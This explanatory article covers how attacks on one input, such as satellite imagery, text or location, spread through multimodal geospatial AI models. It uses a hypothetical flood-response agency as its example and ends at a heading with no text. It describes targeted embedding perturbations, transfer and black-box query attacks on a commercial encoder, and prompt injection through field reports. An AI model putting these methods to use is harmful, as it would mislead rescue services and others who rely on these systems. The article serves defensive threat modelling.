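# How attacks on one input spread through AI models that combine imagery, text and location data

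## How models combine imagery, text and location

Geospatial artificial intelligence is machine learning applied to data about places, including satellite and aerial images, radar, elevation, coordinates, and text that mentions a location. Until a few years ago, most systems took one kind of input and did one job, such as finding buildings in aerial photographs. Laboratories now build larger models, called geospatial foundation models, that take in several kinds of input, or *modalities*, and serve many uses. In *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023) named the variety of modalities as the key technical obstacle to such models, because text, images, movement tracks and map data are each structured differently.

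Combining modalities also means that an attacker who can alter only the satellite image may be able to change how the system interprets a written report about the same place. How far the effect can spread depends a good deal on where the model combines the modalities, which varies by design.

### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

An *encoder* is the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers. This list, called an *embedding*, can be pictured as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number. *A Primer for Earth Data Embeddings* (Carini and Morrissey, 2026) describes an embedding as a compressed representation that keeps the patterns the model learned to treat as important. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, but similar places have embeddings that are close together. For example, deserts on different continents are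 near one another, and so are forests.

Carini and Morrissey also distinguish training from inference. In training, which is expensive and rare, the model learns from a large archive. In inference, the trained model turns new data into embeddings without learning anything further. Tampering during training can therefore affect everyone who later uses the model, while a false image at inference affects only the results that draw on that image.

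Two embeddings count as similar when they point the same way. *Cosine similarity* measures this. One multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 because they point the same way, even though one is twice as long. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0 because they are at right angles. A search engine for satellite images needs little more than this calculation. *Earth Embeddings as Products* (Fang, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) includes a short script for one, which computes the embedding of a query image, takes its cosine with each stored embedding, and keeps the place with the highest score.

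Nothing in the arithmetic makes a photograph of a harbour score well against the harbour's coordinates. Encoders for different modalities start out with unrelated outputs, and *contrastive training* brings them into line. The training data are matched pairs, for instance an image and the coordinates of the place it shows. At each step the trainer takes a batch of *B* pairs, scores every image against every set of coordinates, and computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

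$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(f_i,g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(f_i,g_j)/\tau)}$$

Here *f* stands for the image embeddings and *g* for the coordinate embeddings. The temperature *τ* is a small number that stretches the differences between scores. The fraction is the true partner's share of the total.

Suppose a batch contains three image-location pairs and the temperature is 0.1. An image scores 0.4 with its own coordinates and 0.3 and 0.1 with the other two, which gives the correct match a share of 71% and a loss of 0.35. If training raises the first score to 0.8, the share rises above 99% and the loss falls to about 0.01. Training on millions of pairs moves matching embeddings closer together and mismatched ones farther apart. However, the loss only requires the correct match to score higher than the others in the batch, so the two embeddings need not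 coincide. In practice, image and text embeddings often settle in separate regions of the space, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap.

### An invented flood-response system

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the designs. A river has flooded a district, and an emergency agency runs a system with four inputs: an optical satellite image taken that morning and partly covered by cloud, a radar image, short field reports from crews and residents, and the coordinates attached to those reports. Cloud does not block radar, and calm open water usually looks dark in radar images. The system ranks places for rescue, and a duty officer sends boats in that order. An attacker might want to move one village lower on the list or send boats to a place where nobody is waiting.

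The agency uses all four designs below. It matches field reports to image tiles in a shared embedding space, and it maps the water with a network that fuses optical and radar data. A vision-language model writes the situation summary. For comparison, the agency downloads ready-made embeddings of the same district in an ordinary year. A real agency might well use only one or two of these designs.

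### A shared embedding space

*GeoCLIP* (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) presents a model that estimates where on Earth a photograph was taken. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained contrastively on images and their captions. The GeoCLIP team kept CLIP's weights fixed and added two trainable layers on top. They also built a coordinate encoder that projects latitude and longitude onto a flat map with little distortion, expands them into sets of sine and cosine waves at several frequencies, from coarse to fine, passes each set through a small network and adds the results. Contrastive training aligns the embeddings of photographs with those of their coordinates. To locate a new photograph, the model compares its embedding with a gallery of coordinate embeddings and returns the coordinates with the closest match.

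Because CLIP had already aligned images with captions, GeoCLIP can also search for coordinates that match a written phrase instead of a photograph. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure it. The result is still informative because their own training matched coordinates only with images, never with text, so it was the images that linked text to coordinates.

*UNIGEOCLIP* (Astruc, Trulls and colleagues, 2026) trains five encoders, for aerial images, street-level images, elevation, text and coordinates, and applies the contrastive loss directly to every pair, without an intermediary. One test predicts the coordinates of a street-level image and counts an answer within 100 metres as correct. A version trained on those two modalities alone scored 41.2%, and the version trained on all five scored 69.4%. Some of that gain may come from the larger batches that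 training with text required, but the result suggests that the modalities shape one another's encoders during training, including modalities that a user never supplies.

In a model with a shared embedding space, each encoder runs separately at inference, and the modalities are combined only when their embeddings are compared. Altering an image therefore changes its similarity score with a text but cannot change the text's embedding. In the flood system, tampering with the tile that shows a school leaves the embedding of a report of water up to the school windows unchanged. However, the report may then score higher against another tile, and the system will attach it to that tile instead.

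### Fusion inside one network

*Fusion* combines modalities to produce one result. A builder can stack the raw data, join the internal features, or score each modality separately and combine the scores.

Tessera, a model from the University of Cambridge and partners, is a clear example of joining features (Jaffer, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *TESSERA*). Its input for each 10-metre pixel is a year of optical images from the European satellite mission Sentinel-2 and radar data from its sister mission, Sentinel-1. Each sensor has its own encoder, which condenses data from 40 dates into 128 numbers. The model joins the two lists end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, which combines them into a single list of 128 numbers.

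Astruc and colleagues object to fusion models because these models collapse every input into one representation, so nobody can compare one modality with another afterwards. This is only an inconvenience in a search tool, but it removes a check for a defender, since the finished vector has no separate radar part to compare with the optical part. Anyone who runs Tessera on their own machines can still read out the separate radar and optical lists just before the small network joins them, but this isn't possible with only the finished vectors.

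The training method may also affect how much a tampered image changes the result. Jaffer and colleagues draw two random selections of dates for the same pixel and train the model to give both nearly the same embedding. This keeps the result steady when cloud hides part of the year, but it doesn't guarantee steadiness when an image is false. If a pixel has 40 clear dates, one altered image should have a modest effect. If it has fewer, the model repeats dates to fill the 40 places. With only ten clear dates, each would fill about four places on average, so a single false image should have a larger effect in cloudy regions. This is an inference from the sampling rule, as Jaffer and colleagues tested the model against cloud and sparse labels rather than false images.

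### A language model that takes image features

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. Mai and colleagues contrast CLIP, which learns a joint embedding of images and captions, with Flamingo, an early family of vision-language models that takes encoded images as input alongside words. Usually, an image encoder, often from a CLIP-type model, turns the image into a series of feature vectors, and a connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use. The language model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image features, the prompt and the tokens already generated.

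Here the language model combines the modalities each time it generates a token. In the flood system, the prompt might contain the field reports, the optical image and a few coordinates written as digits, since such models generally have no separate encoder for location. If altered image features lead the model to write early on that the eastern road is dry, the rest of the summary builds on that sentence. The duty officer receives a fluent summary with no similarity score that might look odd.

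### Embeddings computed once and reused by many

In the fourth design, the people who use the embeddings never run the model. A producer computes vectors for the whole land surface and publishes them, and users train small classifiers on top. Fang and colleagues distinguish the model, which anyone with the weights can run on fresh imagery, from the product, a frozen archive tied to the data that went into it. They counted seven such products in December 2025. At that time, OlmoEarth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was a model that users had to run themselves. In *OlmoEarth v1.3*, published in October 2026, Ai2 announced annual embeddings for the whole planet, with 128 numbers for each 10-metre pixel, computed from a year of radar and optical data. Tessera is also available as a ready-made product.

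The largest release of embeddings is probably that of AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) reports more than 1.4 trillion embeddings for each year covered, and lists the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the Brazilian mapping network MapBiomas among the users. Google publishes each embedding as a unit-length vector of 64 numbers, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product.

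AlphaEarth also shows that a multimodal model may not take every type of data it was trained on as input. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on optical, thermal and radar images, laser measurements of vegetation height, elevation, climate and gravity data, land-cover maps, Wikipedia articles with coordinates, and records of species sightings. Most of these served only as targets. During training, the model had to produce embeddings from which it could reconstruct the elevation or climate, or which matched the text for that place. To compute an embedding, it needs only images from Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and the American Landsat satellites, and it receives no coordinates. Because the finished model takes no text as input, a false satellite image could change the embeddings it computes, but an edit to a Wikipedia article could not.

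Producers of any such product combine the data from different sensors before users download it. Fang and colleagues point out that raw imagery comes with physical measurements and cloud masks, which help people explain a result, and that embeddings lose this information. They ask producers to keep better records of provenance, meaning which data went into each vector. They also warn that public image archives keep replacing their files with improved versions, so the exact images used to train a model may no longer exist. An investigator who suspects that one of those images was false could have trouble finding it.

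Annual embeddings also can't show a current flood, because an embedding of last year shows only what the district normally looks like. The European Space Agency's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026) contrasts Tessera and AlphaEarth, which condense long periods into one embedding, with Thor and TerraMind, which work from individual observations. To map this morning's water, the flood agency must compute new embeddings from new images. Ai2's documentation page *Embeddings* describes a service that does this for any region and period. Computing new embeddings brings back a risk that a fixed archive avoids, since anyone who can alter this morning's image can alter its embedding.

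### Perturbations, budgets and access

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, often too small to notice, that someone has computed to make a model err. Random noise of the same size usually does far less harm, because the attacker picks the direction of the change to suit the model. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change *δ* to the input *x* that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible while staying within a limit *ε*:

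$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The *perturbation budget* limits how much an attack can change an image. Digital photographs usually have 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255. A common budget of 8/255 allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range.

That figure does not transfer directly to satellite data, whose values span a much wider range. Brown and colleagues, for example, take the logarithm of optical values before AlphaEarth processes them. A rise of 80 units from a raw value of 500 then becomes more than five times as large as the same rise from 3,000. A small raw change therefore has the largest effect on dark surfaces, which often include water. A robustness figure for a satellite model is hard to interpret without knowing which units the testers used for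 the budget and whether they applied it before or after such a conversion.

The attacker's access matters as much as the budget. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. One with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and observe the results. Tessera's and OlmoEarth's weights are public, so anyone, including defenders, has white-box access to those encoders. AlphaEarth's weights are proprietary, and outsiders can read the embeddings in its published archive but can't submit images. An attacker limited to that archive would use a *surrogate model*, which they can inspect and hope behaves like the target.

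An attack of that sort relies on *transfer*, which means that an attack built on one model also works against another. *Propagation* is the spread of an attack's effect within a single system, from the altered input to other modalities, tasks or outputs. If the attacker prepares a false optical tile on a downloaded encoder and it also fools the agency's own encoder, the attack has transferred. Its effect propagates if the tile then causes the system to put a field report in the wrong place and the village drops down the ranking. Either can happen without the other. A tile that fools the agency's encoder may still leave the ranking unchanged, perhaps because the radar outweighs it, and a high transfer rate in a published test is then poor evidence of whether the attack would affect where the boats go.

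### Where the concern comes from

Concern about the security of these models as a class dates back to at least 2023, when *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Rao, Gao and colleagues) examined the risks at each stage of a model's development and use. A model can memorise home addresses during training. When someone adapts it to a new task, poisoned instructions can plant hidden behaviour. Once it is connected to outside databases and tools, a malicious prompt can extract their data, and false feedback can teach the model incorrect geography.

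Rao and colleagues also noted that some privacy risks arise only when a model combines modalities. A model that links a social media post to a street-level image can reveal where the post's author lives, even if neither does alone. In their example, someone uploads a picture of a building and asks who lives there, and the model lists residents it has connected with the building through their posts.

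In that example, true information leaks out through the link between modalities. An attack on the flood system would use the same kind of link to feed false information in. Rao and colleagues' list does not include small computed changes to satellite images. Their paper was meant to set a research agenda, and they ran no experiments, so it does not show how often any of these attacks would succeed.

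## Who can alter each input

An attack can succeed only if the attacker can reach an input. A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they could change, what resources they would need and whether anyone would notice. For a system that combines modalities, building one starts with tracing the route each input takes to the AI model. The flood agency's optical image passes from a satellite to a ground station, an archive, the agency's servers and then an encoder, and few people can alter it on the way. A field report goes from a phone to a web form, and anyone can send one.

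1. Draw the route of each input, from the thing it describes to the encoder that reads it, and mark every point where someone hands it on.
2. At each point, name who could change it: the public, a contractor, an employee, an intruder, a state.
3. Write down what the change would take in money, skill and access. Keep access to the data apart from access to the model, since a forger with an image editor needs only the data.
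4. Ask who would notice, and how soon. Often the honest answer is nobody.
5. List the other inputs that the system compares or fuses with this one, because a false value can spread to those.
6. Look for evidence that anyone has done it outside a laboratory, and only then rate the likelihood.

Attackers usually take the easiest route to the result they want. Someone who wants a village moved down the rescue list could compute a perturbation for its satellite tile, or could send the agency thirty false reports from somewhere else. The false reports are the likelier attack, and a threat model that covers only the perturbation omits them.

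### Imagery

An attacker can alter an image before the satellite takes it, by changing what is on the ground. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), researchers computed patterns for patches and put the physical patches on or near cars. The patches significantly reduced an object detector's performance on overhead images. Light, weather, season and distance can all make such patches less effective. IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, concluded in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that patches may fool a detector but are easy to spot, and questioned whether they count as camouflage.

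Pixel size also limits the use of patches. In the 10-metre imagery behind Tessera, one pixel covers 100 square metres, more than ten times the area of a car, so a patch would have to be the size of a field to show any pattern. In commercial imagery with 30-centimetre pixels, a car is about 15 pixels long. Patches are therefore a more serious worry for an agency that counts vehicles than for one that maps water.

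To change an image file after capture, an attacker needs access to wherever it is stored, whether at the provider, on a mirror site or on the agency's own servers. The attacker could edit the image by ordinary means, such as pasting dry fields over a flooded road, or add a computed perturbation. Computing a perturbation also requires a model, but the attacker can often use a public one, because many remote-sensing systems start from public models trained on everyday photographs. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) used such models as surrogates in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*. They manipulated selected neurons, the individual units of a network, to produce perturbations that carried over to systems built on the same base.

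In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) tested how well 20 models could screen for manipulated images. Some were pretrained on Earth observation data, and some were vision-language models. The models had to tell genuine images from generated fakes, images with adversarial patches and images with subtle pixel changes. Their main failure was confusing genuine images with subtly changed ones. They were generally better at separating generated fakes and patches, as long as the test images resembled the training images. The tests also showed important limits with variants of a manipulation that the models had not seen in training, and with images from an outside dataset. Zaveri and Maiya warn that a strong benchmark score does not necessarily mean reliable screening in operation.

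In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) measured that drop for wholly generated images. The team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, trained five detectors on its own collection of genuine and fake overhead images. Four of them were between 94% and 99% accurate on genuine and fake images from familiar sources. Their accuracy fell to between 85% and 89% when the fakes came from unfamiliar generators, and to between 69% and 82% when the genuine images also came from new sources. The fifth detector never scored above 70%.

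New image sources are normal in a disaster, when an agency uses images from whichever satellite passes first. In the hardest test, a detector called AIDE recognised 79% of the fakes and 82% of the genuine images. If one tile in a thousand were fake, AIDE would flag about 180 genuine tiles and have a 79% chance of flagging the fake one, so a duty officer would soon learn to ignore its alerts.

Finding the altered part of an image is difficult too. Arndt and colleagues trained a tool called TruFor on an older set of edited satellite images and scored how well the area it marked matched the area that had been altered, with 1 as a perfect match. TruFor scored 0.95 on the older set and 0.27 on their new one. Training on the new images raised the score to 0.80, but objects copied from one part of an image and pasted into another, which can be done without AI, remained among the hardest edits to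 locate.

Older detector results are a poor guide here. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compared two detector designs on a mixture of two earlier collections, but Arndt and colleagues found that detectors trained on either collection averaged only 60% or 64% on others. *Deepfake Geography* also left radar to future work. An attacker would need the same access to stored files to alter the flood system's radar image as to alter an optical one.

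Results on general photographs are more encouraging. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on images from one generator and scored 96% and 99.7% on two test sets from generators it had not seen. On images gathered "in the wild", it stayed above 95%, while most rival detectors scored 46% to 75%, possibly because later processing had weakened the traces they rely on. Satellite images are also heavily processed, so the method might help there, though this is an inference from results on photographs.

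### The Google Earth image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there to get an AI-generated satellite image. In *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), NPR reported that its staff easily made images of a flooded US Capitol and of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. The tool refused none of the requests from Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, which included a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda showed a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, saying that some shared images appeared to break its policies and that it would work on stronger guardrails.

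Google had said that every image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that its other products can read. Korda replied that researchers had quickly disproved this assurance, and that a casual viewer would not bother to check anyway.

Forgers have already faked satellite images without this tool. NPR reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian media carried fake satellite images of damage at a US base in Bahrain, apparently made from Google Earth images with Google's AI. Genuine images later showed that the base had been hit, but not in the way the fakes showed. Checking only whether the base was damaged would therefore not have exposed them.

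Those pictures reached the public through the media, but images enter the flood system by a different route. Jake Godin, of the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that satellite images had been "kind of a safe bet" because companies or institutions usually control them. A forger would still have to break into that supply to replace the morning's satellite image with a generated one. The agency is much more exposed if it also accepts pictures from the public, for instance attached to field reports. Godin also worries about governments dismissing genuine images as fakes.

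### Text

Text is the easiest input to falsify. Anyone with a phone can send a false field report, and whoever uploads a picture can give it a false caption. If the agency's summary tool uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which looks up documents before writing an answer, an attacker may only have to publish a page that the search index will collect. Internal manuals are harder to alter because the attacker needs an employee's account.

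During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a false report that the floor of the New York Stock Exchange was under three feet of water spread on Twitter, and CNN repeated it on air. Journalists could phone the exchange and correct the story within an hour or so, but a crew in a flooded district may have no one to call to check a report.

Text is also harder to screen than images. A generated picture may contain traces of the generator, but a false sentence typed by a person looks like any other sentence and can be detected only by checking it against outside information. Official counts of false disaster reports are scarce, so estimates of how common they are have to rely on single cases and on how easy the reports are to make. A report can also contain instructions aimed at the language model that processes it, a form of the malicious prompts that Rao and colleagues listed in 2023.

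### Location

Most coordinates come from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, whose signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. *Jamming* drowns the signals in noise, while *spoofing* replaces them with counterfeits, so that the receiver reports a wrong position. Spoofing is worse for a defender because it is harder to detect. The International Air Transport Association's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that flight crews usually recognize jamming at once, while spoofing takes longer to detect and sometimes sets off no cockpit warning. Spoofing is also harder to spot in a database, because a spoofed phone sends coordinates that look normal, whereas a jammed phone sends a report with no coordinates.

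Aviation has the best figures. In flight data from more than 300 operators, IATA counted 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 (provisional) in 2025. Aircraft record these losses automatically, so the rise does not depend on pilots' willingness to report. The flight data do not yet include a measure of spoofing, so the only figures for it come from reports. IATA (2026) found that reports of spoofing rose 193% from 2023 to 2025, while reports of jamming rose 67%. Some of the increase in spoofing reports may be because crews have learned to recognise spoofing.

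Interference with satellite navigation is very uneven. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's aviation agency that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025 (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, 2025). In April, the interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region. A Polish state institute recorded significant disruption at its Gdańsk monitoring station on almost two-thirds of days in the first half of August 2026 (Parsonson, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast*, 2026). Farther west, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands on 9 November 2026 (Noëth, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, 2026).

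The source of GPS interference is often unclear. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, quotes a Danish naval officer who mostly blamed Russia for the jamming over Stockholm, and an analyst who traced it to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. IATA regards military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, but small transmitters can also disrupt GPS. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a truck driver passing near Newark Airport in 2012 accidentally disrupted the airport's GPS. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026) reports that spoofing around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures. The US aviation regulator still lacks tools to detect spoofing as it happens, and investigates only after someone reports it.

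EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future and aims to contain it for at least the next three years.

Flight figures probably overstate the risk to people on the ground, because aircraft have a clear line of sight to distant transmitters, while hills or buildings often shield phones. Ships have less shelter. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 ships affected in the second quarter of 2025, eight times the first quarter's total, from GPSPATRON, a company that sells interference monitoring. Ships broadcast their positions over a radio system that does not authenticate messages, so a spoofed ship may pass on its false position, and a crew can also broadcast a false position deliberately.

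Little of this interference is aimed at rescue services. A military spoofer near the flooded district would probably shift the locations of many reports at once, which an attentive officer might notice. Editing a photo's *geotag*, the coordinates stored in its file, moves only one report. Free software can do this in seconds, and the file may show no sign of the change.

### Falsification and attacks that need a model

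The documented cases outside the laboratory all involve plain falsification through jammed and spoofed signals, generated images or false reports. The people responsible did not need access to an AI model that would process these inputs. The cases show that false inputs are common, but none shows a falsehood spreading inside a model that combines modalities.

The geospatial evidence on attacks computed against a model, such as patches and pixel perturbations, comes from experiments. Someone could still have used one outside an experiment, since a good perturbation is hard to see and a successful one might well go unrecorded. But because the evidence is experimental, an agency with little money should deal with false reports and false positions first.

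The likelihoods below are judgements about whether a false input will reach the flood agency, whether or not anyone intended it to. "High" means that similar events happen often and require few resources. "Low" means that an attacker needs privileged access or that the only evidence comes from experiments.

| Input | Attacker | Access needed | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical image, patch on the ground | Someone at the site | The site, and a model to compute the pattern on | Low; very low with 10-metre pixels | Experiments with cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* |
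| Optical image, subtle pixel change | Intruder or employee | Stored files, and the target or a surrogate model | Low | Experiments by Bai and colleagues; weak detection in Zaveri and Maiya |
| Optical image, edited or generated scene in the satellite feed | Intruder or employee | Stored files; no model access | Low | Inference from the ease of making fakes |
| Generated picture attached to a field report | Anyone | A public form and an image generator | Medium | Bahrain fakes reported by NPR |
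| Radar image | Intruder or employee | Stored files | Low | Inference from optical images |
| Field report | Anyone | A phone | High | Hurricane Sandy, 2012; no official counts |
| Document in a search index | Anyone who can publish where the index looks | A web page or an upload | Medium for public sources, low for internal ones | Inference from how such indexes collect documents |
| Coordinates, GNSS interference | Mostly military forces; sometimes individuals | A transmitter within range | High around the Baltic and near conflict zones, low elsewhere | Flight data from IATA; Gdańsk station in Parsonson |
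| Coordinates, edited geotag | Whoever sends the photo | The photo file | Medium | Inference from the ease of editing; no counts |

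## How one altered input misleads a shared embedding

A computed pixel change takes more access than a false field report, but it has the advantage that the picture still looks right. A duty officer who opens the file sees the same dry field, while programs that use the image's embedding treat it as a picture of a flood. Because a shared embedding space makes images and sentences comparable, the attacker can choose the false meaning by typing it.

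### The objective and a worked example

The attacker starts with an image *x* and a text of their choice. The text encoder turns the text into an embedding *t*, which stays the same throughout. The attacker then looks for a change *δ* that makes the embedding of the image, *f*(*x* + *δ*), point as nearly as possible in the direction of *t*:

$$\min_{\delta}\;1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

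The quantity is 1 when the two embeddings are unrelated and 0 when they point the same way. The perturbation budget *ε* keeps the picture looking much the same. Researchers call such an attack *targeted* because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives.

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can calculate whether a small rise or fall in each pixel value would increase the cosine. The attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases the cosine, pulls back any that exceed the budget, and recalculates, often hundreds or thousands of times. This procedure is called *projected gradient descent*. Each change is tiny, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 150,000 values, and the changes can all push the embedding in the same direction.

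Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with three can show the effect. Suppose the text "flooded field" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), the text "dry field" has (0, 1, 0), and a clean image of a dry field has (0.10, 0.30, 0.95). The image's embedding has a length of almost exactly 1, so its first two numbers are its cosines with the two texts, 0.10 with "flooded field" and 0.30 with "dry field". A program that labels tiles therefore picks "dry field" correctly, although 0.30 is far from a perfect match.

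The attacker alters the pixels until the embedding becomes (0.50, 0.10, 0.86). The image now scores 0.50 with "flooded field" and 0.10 with "dry field", so the label changes to "flooded field". The attacker's objective has fallen from 0.90 to 0.50. Suppose the archive also holds a genuine picture of a flooded field, at (0.30, 0.10, 0.95). A search for "flooded field" returns the altered tile first, because it scores 0.50 and the genuine picture scores only 0.30. The false match is closer than any genuine pair in the example. The altered image's embedding has still not moved very far, as the cosine between its old and new positions is about 0.90.

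The attack works so well because genuine pairs are only loosely matched. The contrastive loss only requires the right partner to score higher than the wrong ones, so training can leave a true pair with a similarity of 0.30. An attacker can then alter an input so that it matches a wrong partner with a score anywhere between 0.30 and 1, higher than the true pair's.

### Why tasks unknown to the attacker go wrong

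In a system with a shared embedding, an encoder computes an embedding, *e* = *f*(*x*), and a later program computes a result from it, *y* = *h*(*e*). The attacker needs to know *f* but not *h*, because if two inputs had exactly the same embedding, *h* would give the same result for both, whether it was a classifier, a search engine, or a damage estimator that the agency has not yet written. If the embedding is stored, the error also affects anyone who uses it later.

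The attacker's target can be in a modality that the later program does not accept. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an app that describes pictures aloud for blind users. The app takes no text, but an attacker could change what it says by aligning an image with a chosen text. Errors can also pass into fusion models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes how misleading features from one encoder enter the stage that combines the modalities.

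This argument has a weak step, because an altered image's embedding only moves closer to the target text's embedding and never matches it exactly. The argument therefore holds only if *h* gives similar outputs for nearby embeddings, and if it handles an embedding near a *text* as it would the embedding of a real picture with that meaning. Whether both conditions hold depends on the task.

### The founding experiments

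Zhang, Jha and colleagues at Cornell called their altered inputs *adversarial illusions*. They worked mainly with two public models, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which place images, text and sounds in one space. For each test, they assigned a randomly chosen target to each of about 100 items, so a photograph of a dog might be altered to match a teapot. The results below cover only ordinary photographs and recordings, not satellite data.

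With full access to the encoder, the attack rarely failed on classification. In ImageBind, genuine images had an average score of 0.29 with their own labels. Changing each colour value by at most one brightness level (a budget of 1/255) raised the average score with the false label to 0.57, and ImageBind assigned that label to 93% of the images. At 16/255, the average score reached 0.96 and the attack always succeeded. Against AudioCLIP, the attack succeeded on 90% and 100% of images at the same two budgets. By comparison, ImageBind labelled only 67% of the genuine images correctly.

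The attack also worked on sounds and thermal images. ImageBind was never trained on sounds paired with text, and it matches the two only because both match images, much as text and coordinates do in GeoCLIP. Illusions made from sounds still retrieved the attacker's caption 99% of the time at a moderate perturbation budget. Thermal images were slightly harder to attack. A budget of 1/255 changed few answers, and the attack needed 8/255 to succeed every time. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suggest that a thermal image may give the attacker fewer values to alter because it has one channel instead of three. If they are right, a satellite image with ten or more optical bands should be easier to attack than a radar image with one or two, but that is an inference from street scenes.

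The team also tested models that generate pictures or text from the embedding. BindDiffusion generated new pictures from the embeddings of altered images, and a separate classifier ranked the attacker's label first for 64% of them and in its top five for 92%. None came out as the original subject. For text, the team altered thermal street images to align their embeddings with that of the phrase "A criminal with a gun", then asked PandaGPT, a chat model, to describe the images. About two thirds of its answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered images. One altered embedding could therefore cause errors in several tasks, though less reliably than in classification.

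### Illusions against other encoders

An attacker without the target's weights can build the illusion on a surrogate model. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that this worked very well between related encoders and almost never between unrelated ones. ImageBind extends a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer, a common design for image encoders, while AudioCLIP extends a version that uses an older design called ResNet. Illusions built on a public CLIP with a vision transformer fooled ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP 1% of the time. Illusions built on both designs at once fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time.

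The AudioCLIP figure comes from a partly trained version of the model that is still close to CLIP. Illusions did not carry over to the fully trained version. A geospatial encoder that keeps CLIP's weights frozen, as GeoCLIP does, may therefore be more exposed to this approach than one trained extensively on satellite images, though none of these experiments tested that.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found a different pattern in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. They rebuilt the illusions with half the budget and without knowing the exact wording of the target label. Attacks transferred between ImageBind, AudioCLIP and two public CLIP models succeeded 25% to 35% of the time, about as often across designs as within them. Because the two teams' set-ups differed so much, neither team's figure is a safe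 estimate for an encoder that neither tested.

The best-known result in the founding study shows that an attacker can fool an encoder whose weights are secret. Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked Titan, which Amazon sells as a service, so they could only submit images and read the embeddings that came back. They made random changes and kept the ones that raised the score, which fooled Titan's classification of 30% of images. When they started from illusions already built on public CLIP models, 3% worked at once and 42% worked after further queries. The search took about 18,000 queries per image on average and cost roughly a dollar. The test had only 50 images, so 42% means 21 successes and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

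On Titan, the false pairs were less similar on average (0.42) than genuine pairs (0.47). Classification can still fail, because the false label only has to be closer to that particular image than the other labels are.

A similar search against ImageBind needed fewer queries to mislead classification than to mislead image generation. Zhang, Jha and colleagues first stopped the search as soon as classification failed. At that point 98% of the images had the false label, with an average score of 0.26, just under the genuine average. But when BindDiffusion generated pictures from the same embeddings, the classifier did not rank the attacker's label first for any of them. When the team extended the search to 100,000 queries per image, the average score rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures matched the target.

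### Aiming at a picture instead of a sentence

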